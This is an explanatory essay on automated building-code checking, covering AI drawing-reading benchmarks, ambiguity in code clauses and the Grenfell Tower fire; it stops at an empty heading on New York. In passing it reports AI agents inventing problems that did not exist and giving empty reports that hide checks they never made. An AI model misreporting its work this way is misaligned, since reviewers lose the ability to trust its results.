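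Software has to work out what the lines on a drawing mean, and this is still hard for the best models. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked seven models to rebuild printed bridge and tunnel drawings as editable files. GPT-6 Astra placed the lines almost perfectly, but only 62% of its correctly placed points were on the right layer. A tool that converts drawings into building models before checking them could make the same kind of error as the designer who drew a ramp as a slab.

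Text is the easiest part of a drawing to recover. A PDF exported from design software usually contains text that a program can copy, while a scanned sheet needs optical character recognition (OCR). Either way, a program that extracts the text as one long stream loses each note's position on the sheet, so it may find "30 min" but be unable to tell which door the note refers to.

Symbols need a different method. Some tools use a detector trained on thousands of marked-up plans to recognize symbols such as doors, and others apply hand-written rules about drafting conventions. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, 2026) applies such rules to structural plans and uses an image-reading model to propose corrections. On 50 test plans in August 2026, the system found 92.2% of the columns and 88.6% of the beams. At least 99% of the columns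 and beams it reported were correct, so nearly all its errors were omissions. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei argue that an omission is the safer error because a person can spot it when the software lays its findings over the drawing. But somebody has to look at the overlay, because an automated check won't test a beam that is missing from its list. They also generated all the test plans with one program, and drawings from real offices vary much more.

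The software also needs the drawing's scale. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei's program calculates it by dividing each printed dimension by the length of its line on the sheet, and the result was accurate to within 0.1% for every test plan. If the program finds no dimensions, it assumes a scale of 1:100 and issues a warning. If a door checker did the same with a 1:50 plan, it would double every measurement. A 600 mm door would be recorded as 1,200 mm wide and would pass the American accessibility rule, which requires 815 mm. The person reading the result might not notice the error unless they saw the warning.

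### Counting doors and flats

*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) also tested how well ten general-purpose models that read images could count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 whole floor plans. The table gives the share of plans on which the three best models got the exact number.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
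| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that the models did better on rooms because plans usually label them. A model can find a toilet by reading "WC", but most doors appear only as an arc and a gap in the wall, and drafting offices draw them in different ways. On a separate set of 192 questions about 21 drawings, the best model scored about 95% on reading text, while the stronger models scored between 60% and the high 70s on where things are relative to each other. The team advises against using such models as the only source for checks of escape routes or travel distances.

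The counting test was strict, and some of its conventions were unusual. Each leaf of a double door counted as a separate door, and French doors counted as windows. The instructions explained this, but a model that recognised every door and did not apply the convention would still fail. Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were off by 15% on average, which is better than 39% suggests but still too inaccurate for checking a rule on the number of exits.

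An earlier study, *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2025), included exits among the things it tested. In September 2025, GPT-5 counted the emergency exit doors correctly on 65 of 97 plans (67.0%). The team then added a detector that marked each door with a red box. GPT-5 decided what kind of room each door led to, whether two doors led to the same room, and whether the detector had missed anything. This greatly improved toilet counts on some sets of plans, raising the score on one of them from 68.8% to 95.8%, but GPT-5 counted exit doors correctly on only three more plans (70.1%).

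Zhang and colleagues write that even one counting mistake may be unacceptable when checking compliance, but their scoring compares only totals. If the software misses a real exit and counts a cupboard door instead, the plan is still scored as correct. They also report only whether each total was right, not whether it was too high or too low. Where a code requires at least two exits, counting one too many can produce a false pass, and counting one too few can produce a false alarm.

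In apartment buildings, the software must also tell one flat from the next. In July 2026, Gautam, Acharya and colleagues gave two drawings to a publicly available model trained on floor plans (*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, 2026). On a labelled plan of a single home, it named the rooms correctly and recognised an unlabelled staircase, but it apparently misread one room dimension of 17 feet 4 inches as 11 feet 4 inches. On an unlabelled plan of a whole storey, it reported six one-bedroom flats where there were 15 two-bedroom flats.

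That second mistake could change the result of a check. The Australian design standards the team uses require at least 50 square metres for a one-bedroom flat and 70 for a two-bedroom flat. A two-bedroom flat of 55 square metres would fail, but it would pass if the software counted one bedroom. The nine flats the model left out would not be checked. Two plans and one small model can't show how often this happens, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. The team recommends separate tools for text, symbols and room boundaries instead of one model for everything.

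Some rules need facts that appear only once on a sheet. A rule on sunlight depends on which way the windows face, so the software has to find the north arrow. Gautam and colleagues found that north arrows have no standard form. The symbol may be a plain arrow, a compass rose or the architect's own design. Misreading it would affect the sunlight check for every flat on the plan.

### Finding the right sheet

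A permit application can run to hundreds of sheets, and the facts about one door may be spread over a floor plan, a table of doors and a detail drawing. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, March 2026) tests work with documents like these. It uses real drawings and documents from public projects, in which experts planted errors such as a reference to a detail that doesn't exist or a changed value in the specification. Its 196 tasks are of nine types, and some need only a single sheet while others need a whole drawing set or several documents. The tasks test coordination between documents, not compliance with a building code, but plan reviewers also have to follow references from one document to another.

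The team tested four models as agents that could search files, run commands and turn sheets into images. Each ran once with ordinary tools and once with extra software from the company Nomic, which had already extracted the text, layout and references from each sheet. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for four types of task, without the extra software and then with it.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
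|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 67 → 100 | 83 → 83 | 75 → 100 | 75 → 92 |
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 36 → 71 | 61 → 86 | 36 → 79 | 54 → 79 |
| Find conflicts between specification and drawings | 55 → 72 | 44 → 50 | 29 → 51 | 26 → 64 |
| Review a contractor's product submission | 15 → 19 | 12 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 7 → 23 |

Mankodiya and colleagues conclude that agents often failed because they couldn't find the right sheet. The agents did much better once they had the right material. One reason for the failures is that in 77% of runs the agents used a command that turns a PDF into plain text, which loses the layout. Three of the four named researchers work at Nomic, so they had an interest in this result, but they also report where the software didn't help. It slightly lowered the average score for finding broken references, and it made little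 difference to product submissions, where the agents reported many problems that did not exist. The test was also small, with 12 tasks on finding the right sheet, each run once.

The agents also had trouble reading the drawings themselves. In one type of task, they had to check whether a note correctly described the part its line pointed to. They always found errors that were evident from the text alone, but scored 5% when they had to follow the line to the part, even though they had looked at images of the sheets.

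Newer models have largely overcome the search problem, at least on clean drawings. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested models on 330 questions, first giving them the sheets with the answer plus two similar ones, then making them search a set of about 30 sheets. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% when given the sheets and 94.5% when it had to find them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, scored 69.4% on the search version, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 40.0% to 8.2%. Guessing adds almost nothing to these scores, because each question had six options, of which one to four were correct, and the model had to choose exactly the right ones.

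The results don't apply directly to plan review. The drawings were clean prints of bridges and tunnels, with no scans or handwritten corrections. Each question also specified what to look for, whereas a reviewer has to notice errors that nobody has pointed out. Even GPT-6 Astra scored only 87% on its weakest category, questions about which objects a count includes.

### When "nothing found" becomes "nothing wrong"

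Suppose a rule requires every door between a corridor and an escape stair to resist fire for 60 minutes. Drawings usually give this rating in a door schedule, a table that lists each door by its number. One floor has 12 such doors. Eleven are numbered on the plan and listed in the schedule, ten rated for 60 minutes and one for 30. The designer forgot to number the twelfth, so the program can't match it to any row.

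A program that looks for violations will search for doors rated below 60 minutes and find the 30-minute door. After the designer replaces that door, the next run reports no violations. The twelfth door never appears because it has no rating, and an empty rating doesn't count as below 60. Searching instead for doors whose rating is *not* at least 60 may not help. In SQL, the most common database language, that search also skips doors with no rating, so the programmer has to search for empty ratings explicitly.

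A safer program starts from the doors and gives each one a result. It would report 11 passes and one manual check, which have to add up to the 12 doors on the plan. Gautam and colleagues include a result like the manual check, "indeterminable", in their design, and ARCHER's ALERT serves the same purpose.

This safeguard fails if the software never found the twelfth door, because it would then have 11 doors and 11 results, and the report would look complete. To catch the omission, the software needs a second source, such as the gaps in the walls. The total number of doors in the schedule will not help if the missing door has no row there, which is likely.

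An LLM agent can hide a missing fact in the same way. Of the 14 tasks on notes in AEC-Bench, two had errors that the agent could find from the text alone, ten had errors that it could find only by following a line, and two had no errors. Without the extra software, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each scored 28.6%, or four tasks out of 14. An agent would get the same score by finding the two errors in the text and reporting nothing on the other 12 sheets. Its empty reports on the ten faulty sheets would look the same as its correct empty reports on the two sheets without errors, unless it also listed the notes it had traced.

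## What happens when a clause is ambiguous?

A program can have every relevant fact about a room and still be unable to decide whether the room complies. *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) quotes two sentences from English healthcare guidance about the children's play area beside a waiting room. The first sets the size at 2 square metres per child, allowing for one child per ten waiting places and at least three children. A waiting room with 80 places therefore needs a play area of 16 square metres, which software can check. The second is that the play area should be "safe and secure", which no single measurement can settle. If the software tests only the size and reports "play area: pass", its user may believe that it checked both.

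### Kinds of ambiguity

Building code requirements can be unclear for different reasons, which need different remedies, but people who write about codes often call any unclear requirement ambiguous. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning but no exact boundary. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. In building codes, "adequate", "sufficient" and "small" are vague in the same way.

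Grammar can also give a sentence two readings. Suppose a code requires a central handrail on "stairs and ramps wider than 2 metres". If the width applies only to the ramps, every stair needs one, but if it applies to both, a stair 1.5 metres wide does not. A reader may take the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, which Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, call unconscious disambiguation. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) note that a customer and a software developer can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. If a programmer misreads the handrail rule this way, the software's output won't show that another reading existed.

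Other clauses depend on terms that nobody has defined. Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Using Machine Learning for Automated Detection of Ambiguity in Building Requirements*, give the example "Additional space may be required for special baths." The sentence doesn't specify which baths are special or how much space they need. An experienced hospital planner may know both, but a program can't use that knowledge until somebody writes it down. Even a definition can be incomplete. The French program, which finds the "highest storey" by elevation, will pick the roof if a designer has recorded it as a storey.

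Two documents can each be clear and still contradict each other. Kumar and Roussinov (2024), in *NLP-based Regulatory Compliance*, cite official counts that add up to 825 standards, guidance documents and laws that apply to building design in the UK. Their example of a conflict is an old one from the United States, about ramps between the pavement and the road. Federal accessibility guidelines required the transition to the road to be flush, but California's building code required a half-inch lip at the bottom so that people with impaired vision could detect the edge. No ramp could meet both requirements, so a program that tested each clause separately would have rejected every possible design.

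A drafter may leave a decision open on purpose. If a code requires step-free access "where practicable", somebody has to weigh the slope of the site and the cost of the work against the benefit to the building's users. Software that replaces the phrase with a fixed slope limit changes the rule by removing that judgment.

Zhang, Ma and Nisbet (2023), in *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*, classify ambiguity by its cause. They drew their categories from the clauses of England's Health Building Notes, the series that contains the play-area sentences. Regulators intend some of the ambiguity. The authors trace the unintended ambiguity to the use of language, to tacit knowledge (what experts know and leave unsaid), and to reasons specific to automated checking. The handrail sentence would be a problem of language, and the special baths probably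 one of tacit knowledge. The parking bay that a program can measure in four ways looks like a problem specific to automated checking, because a person would rarely see a difficulty.

The cause of an ambiguity determines who can fix it. A drafter can rewrite the handrail sentence, and a hospital planner can list the special baths. A clause that the regulator deliberately left open should stay open, but software still has to do something when it reaches one.

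### Where the 53% figure comes from

Zhang, Ma and Nisbet also write that existing systems can handle only requirements with numbers or specified properties, which leaves people to check 53% of building requirements by hand, mainly because of ambiguity. That figure comes from Soliman-Junior and colleagues, who measured something narrower than building codes in general, so it doesn't establish a limit on automating them.

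One study divided five documents that matter for the design of a local health centre in England into 3,816 separate requirements. Four of the documents are National Health Service guidance. The fifth, on access to buildings, supports the building regulations and supplied 456 of the requirements, or 12%. Three researchers judged that 53% of the requirements could not be rewritten as logical statements that are either true or false.

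The team applied the word "ambiguous" to only 2% of requirements, those in which neither numbers nor description predominated, and not to that 53%. They classified 49.7% as subjective, meaning that experts could reasonably disagree about whether a design complies, and gave subjectivity as the main reason requirements could not be turned into logical statements. Two years later, Zhang and Ma cited the paper for the claim that up to 53% of building rules can be ambiguous, although it covered only five documents, mostly guidance for healthcare buildings.

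The figure is also uncertain for the five documents themselves. The researchers judged each sentence as written, so they included "adequate sound insulation" in the 53%, even though another NHS document sets acceptable levels. An analyst who followed the reference could turn that requirement into a check. Other judgements look too generous. The team counted "Automatic movement-detected lighting should be considered in toilets and washrooms" as a requirement a computer can test. A program can check whether the sensors are in the model, but not whether anybody considered them, which is all the sentence requires.

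The percentage also depends on which documents were chosen. Almost half of the 3,816 requirements came from one note on clinical rooms, which is full of dimensions, while most of the general design guidance was subjective.

The same paper contains a second 53% figure, with nearly the opposite meaning. In one of the five documents, 419 of the 782 requirements could become logical statements. Solibri, the commercial checker, could test 221 of these, which is 53% of the 419 but only 28% of all 782. It could not test the rest of the 419 because of the limits of its templates, not because of unclear wording.

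### Why some vagueness is not a drafting fault

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules always leave some cases open, however carefully they are drafted. He called this "open texture". His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or an electric toy car. According to Hart, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided in advance what they want in each one. In the case of the toy car, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and the child's pleasure in driving it.

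Singapore's requirement for "enough ventilation" in a kitchen is ambiguous even leaving aside the word "enough", because it can be unclear what counts as a kitchen. Whether an office corner with a sink, a microwave and a portable induction hob is a kitchen depends on why kitchens need ventilation, and the people who wrote the rule may have been thinking of gas stoves. A longer definition, perhaps one that mentions heat or grease, could settle this case but not others involving equipment that nobody sells yet.

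A clause can be open to interpretation even when it sets a numerical limit. If a code defines a small room as one under 10 square metres, a program still needs a rule for whether that area includes an alcove or the floor beneath a sloping ceiling. Better drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but can't eliminate them, so a checking system needs a way to handle them.

### A window in a small room

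*Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming* (Arias, Törmä and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to do this, using a rule from a building regulation. Under the rule, a room must have at least one window, and each window must be wider than 0.60 metres. If the room is small, the width can be between 0.50 and 0.60 metres.

The rule does not define "small". Arias and colleagues count a room under 10 square metres as small and a room over 20 square metres as not small. For a room in between, such as one of 15 square metres, the program gives two answers, one on the assumption that the room is small and one on the assumption that it is not.

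This uncertainty affects the final result only for some windows. For a room with one window, the outcomes are:

| Window width | Room under 10 m² | Room of 10 to 20 m² | Room over 20 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.55 m | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
| 0.65 m | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A room of 15 square metres with a 0.55-metre window passes if the room counts as small and fails if it does not. With a 0.45-metre window it fails either way, and with a 0.65-metre window it passes either way. A program that sent every room of 10 to 20 square metres to a person would waste much of that person's time, because it needs to send only those with a window in the narrow range where the meaning of "small" changes the result.

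The program also gives two answers when a room's area is missing from the model. Arias and colleagues modelled a hotel with eight rooms but recorded the areas of only three, which were 25, 5 and 15 square metres. The 15-square-metre room and the five rooms without an area all came back as possibly small and possibly not. The designer has to supply the missing areas, but the 15-square-metre room is fully modelled, so the authority has to decide what "small" means. A report should distinguish these two cases, or a designer may search the model for an error that isn't there.

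Another problem arises when several rules use the same ambiguous word, such as "small". Suppose another rule limits the number of beds in small rooms. An applicant would benefit if the program treated the 15-square-metre room as small when checking its window but not when counting its beds. Arias and colleagues point out that a program in Prolog, a common logic language, can make such inconsistent assumptions unless the programmer prevents it. Their own system, s(CASP), keeps the assumption the same throughout each scenario.

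It also keeps the output readable by reporting only the assumptions that matter to each room. For the eight rooms it produced 14 answers, one for each of the two clear cases and two for each of the six doubtful ones. Another well-known solver listed every combination of answers for the six doubtful rooms, 64 in all. With 16 rooms, the first solver produced 30 answers and the second 16,384.

Arias and colleagues handled the vague word "small" with great care, but the window check printed in their paper mishandles "each", which is not vague. The rule applies to each window, but the program succeeds as soon as it finds one that is wide enough. A large room with one window of 0.70 metres and another of 0.45 metres would therefore pass when it should fail.

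### Settling the question in advance

Most developers would probably choose a single number instead. If the software treats every room under 15 square metres as small, it can decide every case. But a 0.55-metre window will then be legal in a room of 14.9 square metres and illegal in one of 15.1, although the drafters never chose that limit. Zhang and Ma describe a similar earlier method, which replaced a phrase such as "well illuminated" with a minimum light level. They also cite research by Li and colleagues arguing that such choices need supporting evidence. Studies of eyesight may support a light level, but the only reason for choosing 15 square metres would be that it is halfway between 10 and 20.

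People can read and object to a number that a city council adopts. If a software company chooses the number instead, it has in effect amended the code, and applicants may never see the change. For example, a pre-screening tool with a hidden limit of 15 square metres would lead designers to widen windows that a reviewer might have accepted.

Fuzzy logic replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A room of 10 square metres could be small to degree 1, a room of 15 square metres to degree 0.5, and a room of 20 square metres to degree 0. The required window width could then rise from 0.50 to 0.60 metres as the room grows, reaching 0.55 metres at 15 square metres. This is fairer near the boundary, since a slightly larger room needs only a slightly wider window. But the straight line between the two limits is also invented, and the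 permit decision must still be yes or no. For a 0.55-metre window, the sliding scale amounts to a limit of 15 square metres, just like the fixed number. Fuzzy scores are more useful for sorting doubtful cases so that a reviewer can check the most serious ones first.

An official interpretation has more authority. The body responsible for the code decides what a term means, publishes the decision and applies it to later cases. Singapore's clause documents and the French working groups' statements come close to this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the value of such procedures, which leave a record of the reasoning, have identifiable authors and allow appeals. The work takes experts' time and is never quite finished, because each new edition of the code can make an interpretation obsolete. In the United States, where thousands of local governments enforce codes, a small city may lack the staff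 to do this and would have to rely on the publisher of the model code.

A manual check result is the easiest response to program, and it works for vague words as well as for ARCHER's doubtful parking bays. It leaves the decision with a person who has the authority to make it, but it saves no time unless the software also does some of the preparatory work. A reviewer learns almost nothing from "Manual check: window". A better entry would be "Room 15 m², window 0.55 m; complies only if this room counts as small", which lets the reviewer go straight to the question the code leaves open.

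If the city records each manual decision and the reasons for it, the next reviewer who meets a 15-square-metre room will have a precedent to follow. These decisions can gradually become official interpretations, based on real cases rather than a drafter's guesses. This works only if somebody maintains the record and reviewers consult it. Otherwise, two reviewers may treat identical rooms differently.

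### Finding the unclear clauses by machine

An analyst who wants to send doubtful clauses to an expert first has to find them. Zhang and Ma tried to automate this step. They labelled 237 of 464 sentences from two Health Building Notes as ambiguous, including sentences with vague words or missing details. They then trained a simple classifier on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every sentence had been used for testing.

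The preferred version of the classifier represented each sentence by its sequences of three consecutive words. It found 99.0% of the ambiguous sentences, and 71.1% of the sentences it flagged were ambiguous, compared with 51% of all the sentences. Applied to all 464 sentences, those rates would mean about 330 flags and only two or three ambiguous sentences missed. An expert would still have to read 71% of the sentences, about 130 fewer than without the classifier.

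Another version weighted individual words by how distinctive they were. It was more accurate overall (83.0% against 78.2%), but it found only 86.2% of the ambiguous sentences, so it would have missed about 33 of the 237. Zhang and Ma reasonably argue that a missed sentence is the worse error, because a programmer will then encode one reading without knowing there is another.

The result may not carry over to other codes. The training set is so small that most three-word sequences in a new sentence will not have appeared in it, and the classifier may have reached its high score partly by classifying unfamiliar text as ambiguous. If so, it would flag most of a fire code, which uses different vocabulary. The same two researchers labeled all the sentences, and the training and test sentences came from the same documents. Zhang and Ma acknowledge that they need more data and suggest trying more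 complex models.

Finding conflicts is harder because the software has to compare sentences that may be in different documents. Kumar and Roussinov worked with architects and compliance engineers, who planted contradictions and ambiguities in a set of British requirements for GPT-4 to find. The paper reports that the model found a significant number but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how many it missed. Planted contradictions are also probably more obvious than ones that survived years of revision.

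A Korean system has better evidence. *Conflict and Overlap Classification in Construction Standards Using a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an LLM that compares pairs of sentences from Korean construction standards and labels them as conflicting, overlapping or neutral. To save computing time, it reasons at length only about pairs that look suspicious. It labelled 97.9% of real sentence pairs correctly. Its average F-measure over the three labels was lower, at 0.907, which suggests that it did worse on the less common labels, probably the conflicts and overlaps that drafters need to find. Its developers have put it online for people who write and revise the standards. Finding a conflict at that stage is better than finding it during plan review, when neither the reviewer nor the software company can change the text.

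### Does an LLM read a clause the same way twice?

An LLM can also resolve the ambiguity itself. Asked whether a 0.55-metre window is acceptable in a room of 15 square metres, it will usually give an answer with reasons, even though the rule does not settle the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse": a term has several legitimate interpretations, and the model returns just one. They accept that software often has to choose an interpretation, as people and institutions do all the time. They worry about LLMs in particular because so many people consult the same few models, users tend to treat a polished answer as final, and the choice has no identifiable author to appeal to.

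Such a tool should produce the same result from the same facts every time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 questions based on real court cases. Each question set out the facts and both sides' arguments, and the model had to choose which party should win. They set the "temperature", which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes gave opposite answers to exactly the same question.

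In October 2025, Purushothama, Min and colleagues changed the question instead, in *Prompting from the bench*. Some American judges had begun asking LLMs what ordinary people understand by a word in a contract or a statute. One case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under a builder's insurance policy. The team asked 15 models, including GPT-4, whether the policy covered the loss in 138 invented insurance disputes like this one.

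They put each question in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no?", another ended "no or yes?", and others added a negative, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or swapped the order of two options. None of these changes affects the facts or the policy, but the models' conclusions were inconsistent across the wordings. Their answers also agreed only moderately, at best, with those of 1,338 Americans who had considered the same disputes. The people could choose "can't decide", while the models had to answer yes or no. A building tool with the same restriction could not report the 15-square-metre room as undecided, as it should.

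Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to wording. In plan review, an applicant usually can't edit the tool's instructions but does write the notes on the drawings. A sensitive model might reach different results for "corridor lighting adequate" and "corridor lighting not inadequate".

The models in both tests are old for late 2026, and a more recent experiment suggests that sensitivity to wording has fallen. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases in which two treatments each had something in their favour. The researchers rewrote the phrases describing what was at stake, changing 20% to 100% of the words while keeping the meaning. On average the models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time at every level of rewriting,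 compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. As a control, the researchers also reversed the meaning of the phrases, for example by switching which treatment the patient preferred.

This is encouraging, but it covers medical decisions, not the interpretation of a rule. The rewriting also left the rest of each case unchanged, whereas Purushothama and colleagues varied the form of the question, which may be a harder test. And 3% is not negligible for a permit tool. If a design contains 200 items that need judgement, rerunning the same drawings would change about six results. An applicant could also resubmit a rejected design. If an unacceptable item had an independent 3% chance of passing on each run, it would have a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. A city can prevent this by storing the first result and reopening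 it only when the drawing or the clause changes.

Consistent readings can still be wrong. When Wan and colleagues asked about lighting in a bank, the larger models often made the same mistake of using the wrong appendix. A model that always treated 15 square metres as small would be consistent, but it would spread that unofficial limit to every city that used the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as a shift of power from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy the model.

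An LLM is better suited to finding the possible readings of a clause than to choosing between them. A tool could ask it for every reasonable reading, run a check for each one and compare the results, as Arias and colleagues did for "small". If all the results are the same, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that building. If the results differ, a person decides. The model may still miss a reading, which is one reason to rerun the request in different words.

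### Rewriting the code or keeping the discretion

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by writing clearer rules. Soliman-Junior and colleagues distinguish natural from artificial subjectivity. A "safe and secure" play area is naturally subjective because safety and security are abstract qualities that nobody can measure directly. "Adequate sound insulation" is artificially subjective because sound is measurable, and the drafter could have stated a level or cited the document that states it. They also call "adequate space" around equipment for maintenance artificially subjective, because drafters could replace it with dimensions based on how much room a worker needs.

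They recommend removing artificial subjectivity, defining words such as "must", "should" and "may", and marking the requirements that software can already check. These changes would help people too, since designers would not have to guess what "adequate" means when the answer is in another document. The American steel specification became simpler to use after Fenves's work on it. However, Soliman-Junior and colleagues' figure of 49.7% combines both kinds of subjectivity, so it does not show how many requirements a redraft could make checkable.

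Some requirements are hard to make precise. "Flexible enough" waiting areas could be defined more clearly, but Soliman-Junior and colleagues concede that the new version might still be naturally subjective. The people they interviewed, who included healthcare architects, worried that automation would interfere with creative design. They valued tools that combine software with human judgement and saw them as a permanent arrangement, whereas researchers often treat them as a step towards full automation.

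Discretion may also make people think harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some uncertainty in the law keeps people attentive. Her evidence includes streets where planners removed some of the signs and markings, and drivers slowed down and had fewer accidents because they had to watch each other. Similarly, an architect who has to make a play area "safe and secure" might think about who can see the children and how easily they could wander off, but might not consider these things if given only a list of dimensions to meet.

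The comparison with driving is limited because a driver who misjudges a junction finds out within seconds, while an architect may never hear about a badly placed play area. Vague rules also waste applicants' time and money because applicants cannot predict what a reviewer will accept. Such rules make it easier for a reviewer to favour one applicant over another. These drawbacks are hard to justify for something measurable with a known safe limit, such as the strength of a beam.

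A code can use different approaches for different clauses. In New Zealand, software can check the Acceptable Solutions while people judge the Alternative Solutions. The window rule could similarly state that rooms under 10 square metres are small and rooms over 20 are not, and leave the rooms in between to the reviewer, with published reasons for each decision. Designers who wanted certainty could make the window wider than 0.60 metres.

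## Can a design pass every check and still defeat the purpose of the code?

The window rule sometimes needs a person because "small" has no agreed limit. Other clauses leave no such doubt, and a program can apply them exactly as written and still accept a building that the drafters wanted to prevent. The argument that this can happen has four steps:

1. A rule that fixes a measurement or a material stands in for a purpose. The accessibility standard asks for a clear width of 815 mm so that a wheelchair user can get through the door.
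2. Drafters choose the measurement with familiar kinds of building in mind.
3. A building of an unfamiliar kind can have the right measurement and defeat the purpose.
4. A program compares the building only with the measurement, so it accepts the building.

The last step is true of any check on a prescriptive requirement, but the other steps need testing. Some rules serve several purposes, or a purpose that nobody wrote down. Codes also contain overlapping rules, so a design that meets one rule but defeats its purpose often breaks another. For example, a door of the right width that opens onto a high step meets the width rule but breaks the threshold rule. The argument matters in practice only when no other rule stops the design.

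### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a block of flats in west London where a fire killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. During a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016, contractors covered its concrete walls with insulation boards and aluminium panels. The panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that the choice of these panels was primarily responsible for the rapid spread of the fire.

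Two documents applied to the new walls. Functional requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations, which are law, requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B, the government's guidance, described ways to meet it. Designers could rely on a full-scale fire test of the wall system or follow limits on materials. Under those limits, the outer surface had to reach Class 0, a rating for how a surface behaves in fire, at heights above 18 metres. If the building had a storey at 18 metres or higher, any insulation in the wall had to be of "limited combustibility". The wall also needed barriers to stop fire travelling through its cavities.

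The Inquiry reads the Class 0 rule as covering the face of a panel, and the combustibility rule as covering insulation. On that reading, neither rule applied to the plastic inside the panel.

The Grenfell design did not fully meet the wording, though, because neither of the insulation products on the tower complied with the guidance on combustible materials. A program with accurate data about them would have rejected the wall. If the designers had instead used mineral wool, properly placed barriers and panels with a Class 0 surface, the wall would have met every limit on materials, but a continuous layer of plastic would still have run up the outside of the building. In *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, the legal scholar David Campbell complains that the Inquiry did not sufficiently distinguish different forms of non-compliance. Campbell is writing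 about the manufacturers, but software needs a similar distinction. Better checking would have caught the insulation, but catching the panels' plastic core would have taken a different rule or a person thinking about fire.

The guidance did state the purpose at the start of its section on external walls, which said that the outside of a building "should not provide a medium for fire spread" where this was likely to endanger people. A developer turning that section into checks could encode the height, surface class and combustibility class, but this sentence has no number to encode. The easiest course would be to leave it out, and the tool would then test every limit but not the most important requirement.

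The Inquiry explains that the guidance on escape from flats assumed a fire would rarely spread beyond the flat where it began, so residents elsewhere could stay put. That was reasonable for a concrete tower, where flames might reach the flat above through the windows but would go little further. The assumption stopped being true when builders began to cover towers with combustible materials, which let fire spread between flats on the outside. The Inquiry calls the failure to appreciate this "a fundamental flaw" in the guidance. Another public aim, energy efficiency, had encouraged the use of such materials by driving the growth of the cladding market.

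By the time of the refurbishment, however, experts had already identified the danger. The Building Research Establishment warned in 2003 that fire could spread rapidly through the outer layers of a building. In 2013 it added that panels with good surface ratings could still carry fire upwards once they were alight. In June 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represents the people who approve building work, pointed out that a surface rating does not make a material non-combustible. The second step of the argument therefore understates regulators' responsibility, because a rule can also fail to serve its purpose when experts have noticed the problem and nobody has rewritten the rule.

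### How guidance came to count as proof

Approved Document B was never mandatory, and following it did not guarantee that a building met the law. But the Inquiry found that many construction professionals routinely treated it as "a definitive statement of the requirements of the Building Regulations". It thought this inevitable when guidance is written in prescriptive terms without a clear warning. Many professionals were uncomfortable with the broad language of the functional requirements and wanted to be told what to do. Many also lacked the competence to use that language to choose materials.

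In this way, people came to treat a limit on one property as proof of general safety. The Inquiry describes a widely held view that a panel with a Class 0 surface was safe on any kind of building. Most witnesses who discussed the refurbishment's design either thought that it followed the material limits or did not know which route it followed. People also had a legal reason to rely on the guidance, because they could cite compliance with it in court as "tending to negative liability".

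Software could easily strengthen this habit. As with the play area in the healthcare guidance, a bare "external fire spread: pass" would hide what the tool had not tested. An accurate report would be "meets the material limits in Approved Document B; requirement B4(1) not tested". The Inquiry recommended a similar warning in every section of the guidance. The UK government has accepted the recommendation in full but is still working on it, and expects to publish recommendations for updating the document in 2027, according to its *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

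English reviewers had legal grounds to object to a combustible wall even if it met every limit in the guidance. A local authority had to refuse plans that showed a breach of the Building Regulations, which include B4(1), or attach conditions to them. Reviewers in New York had no equivalent grounds to object when developers began to leave large parts of their towers empty.

### New York's empty floors

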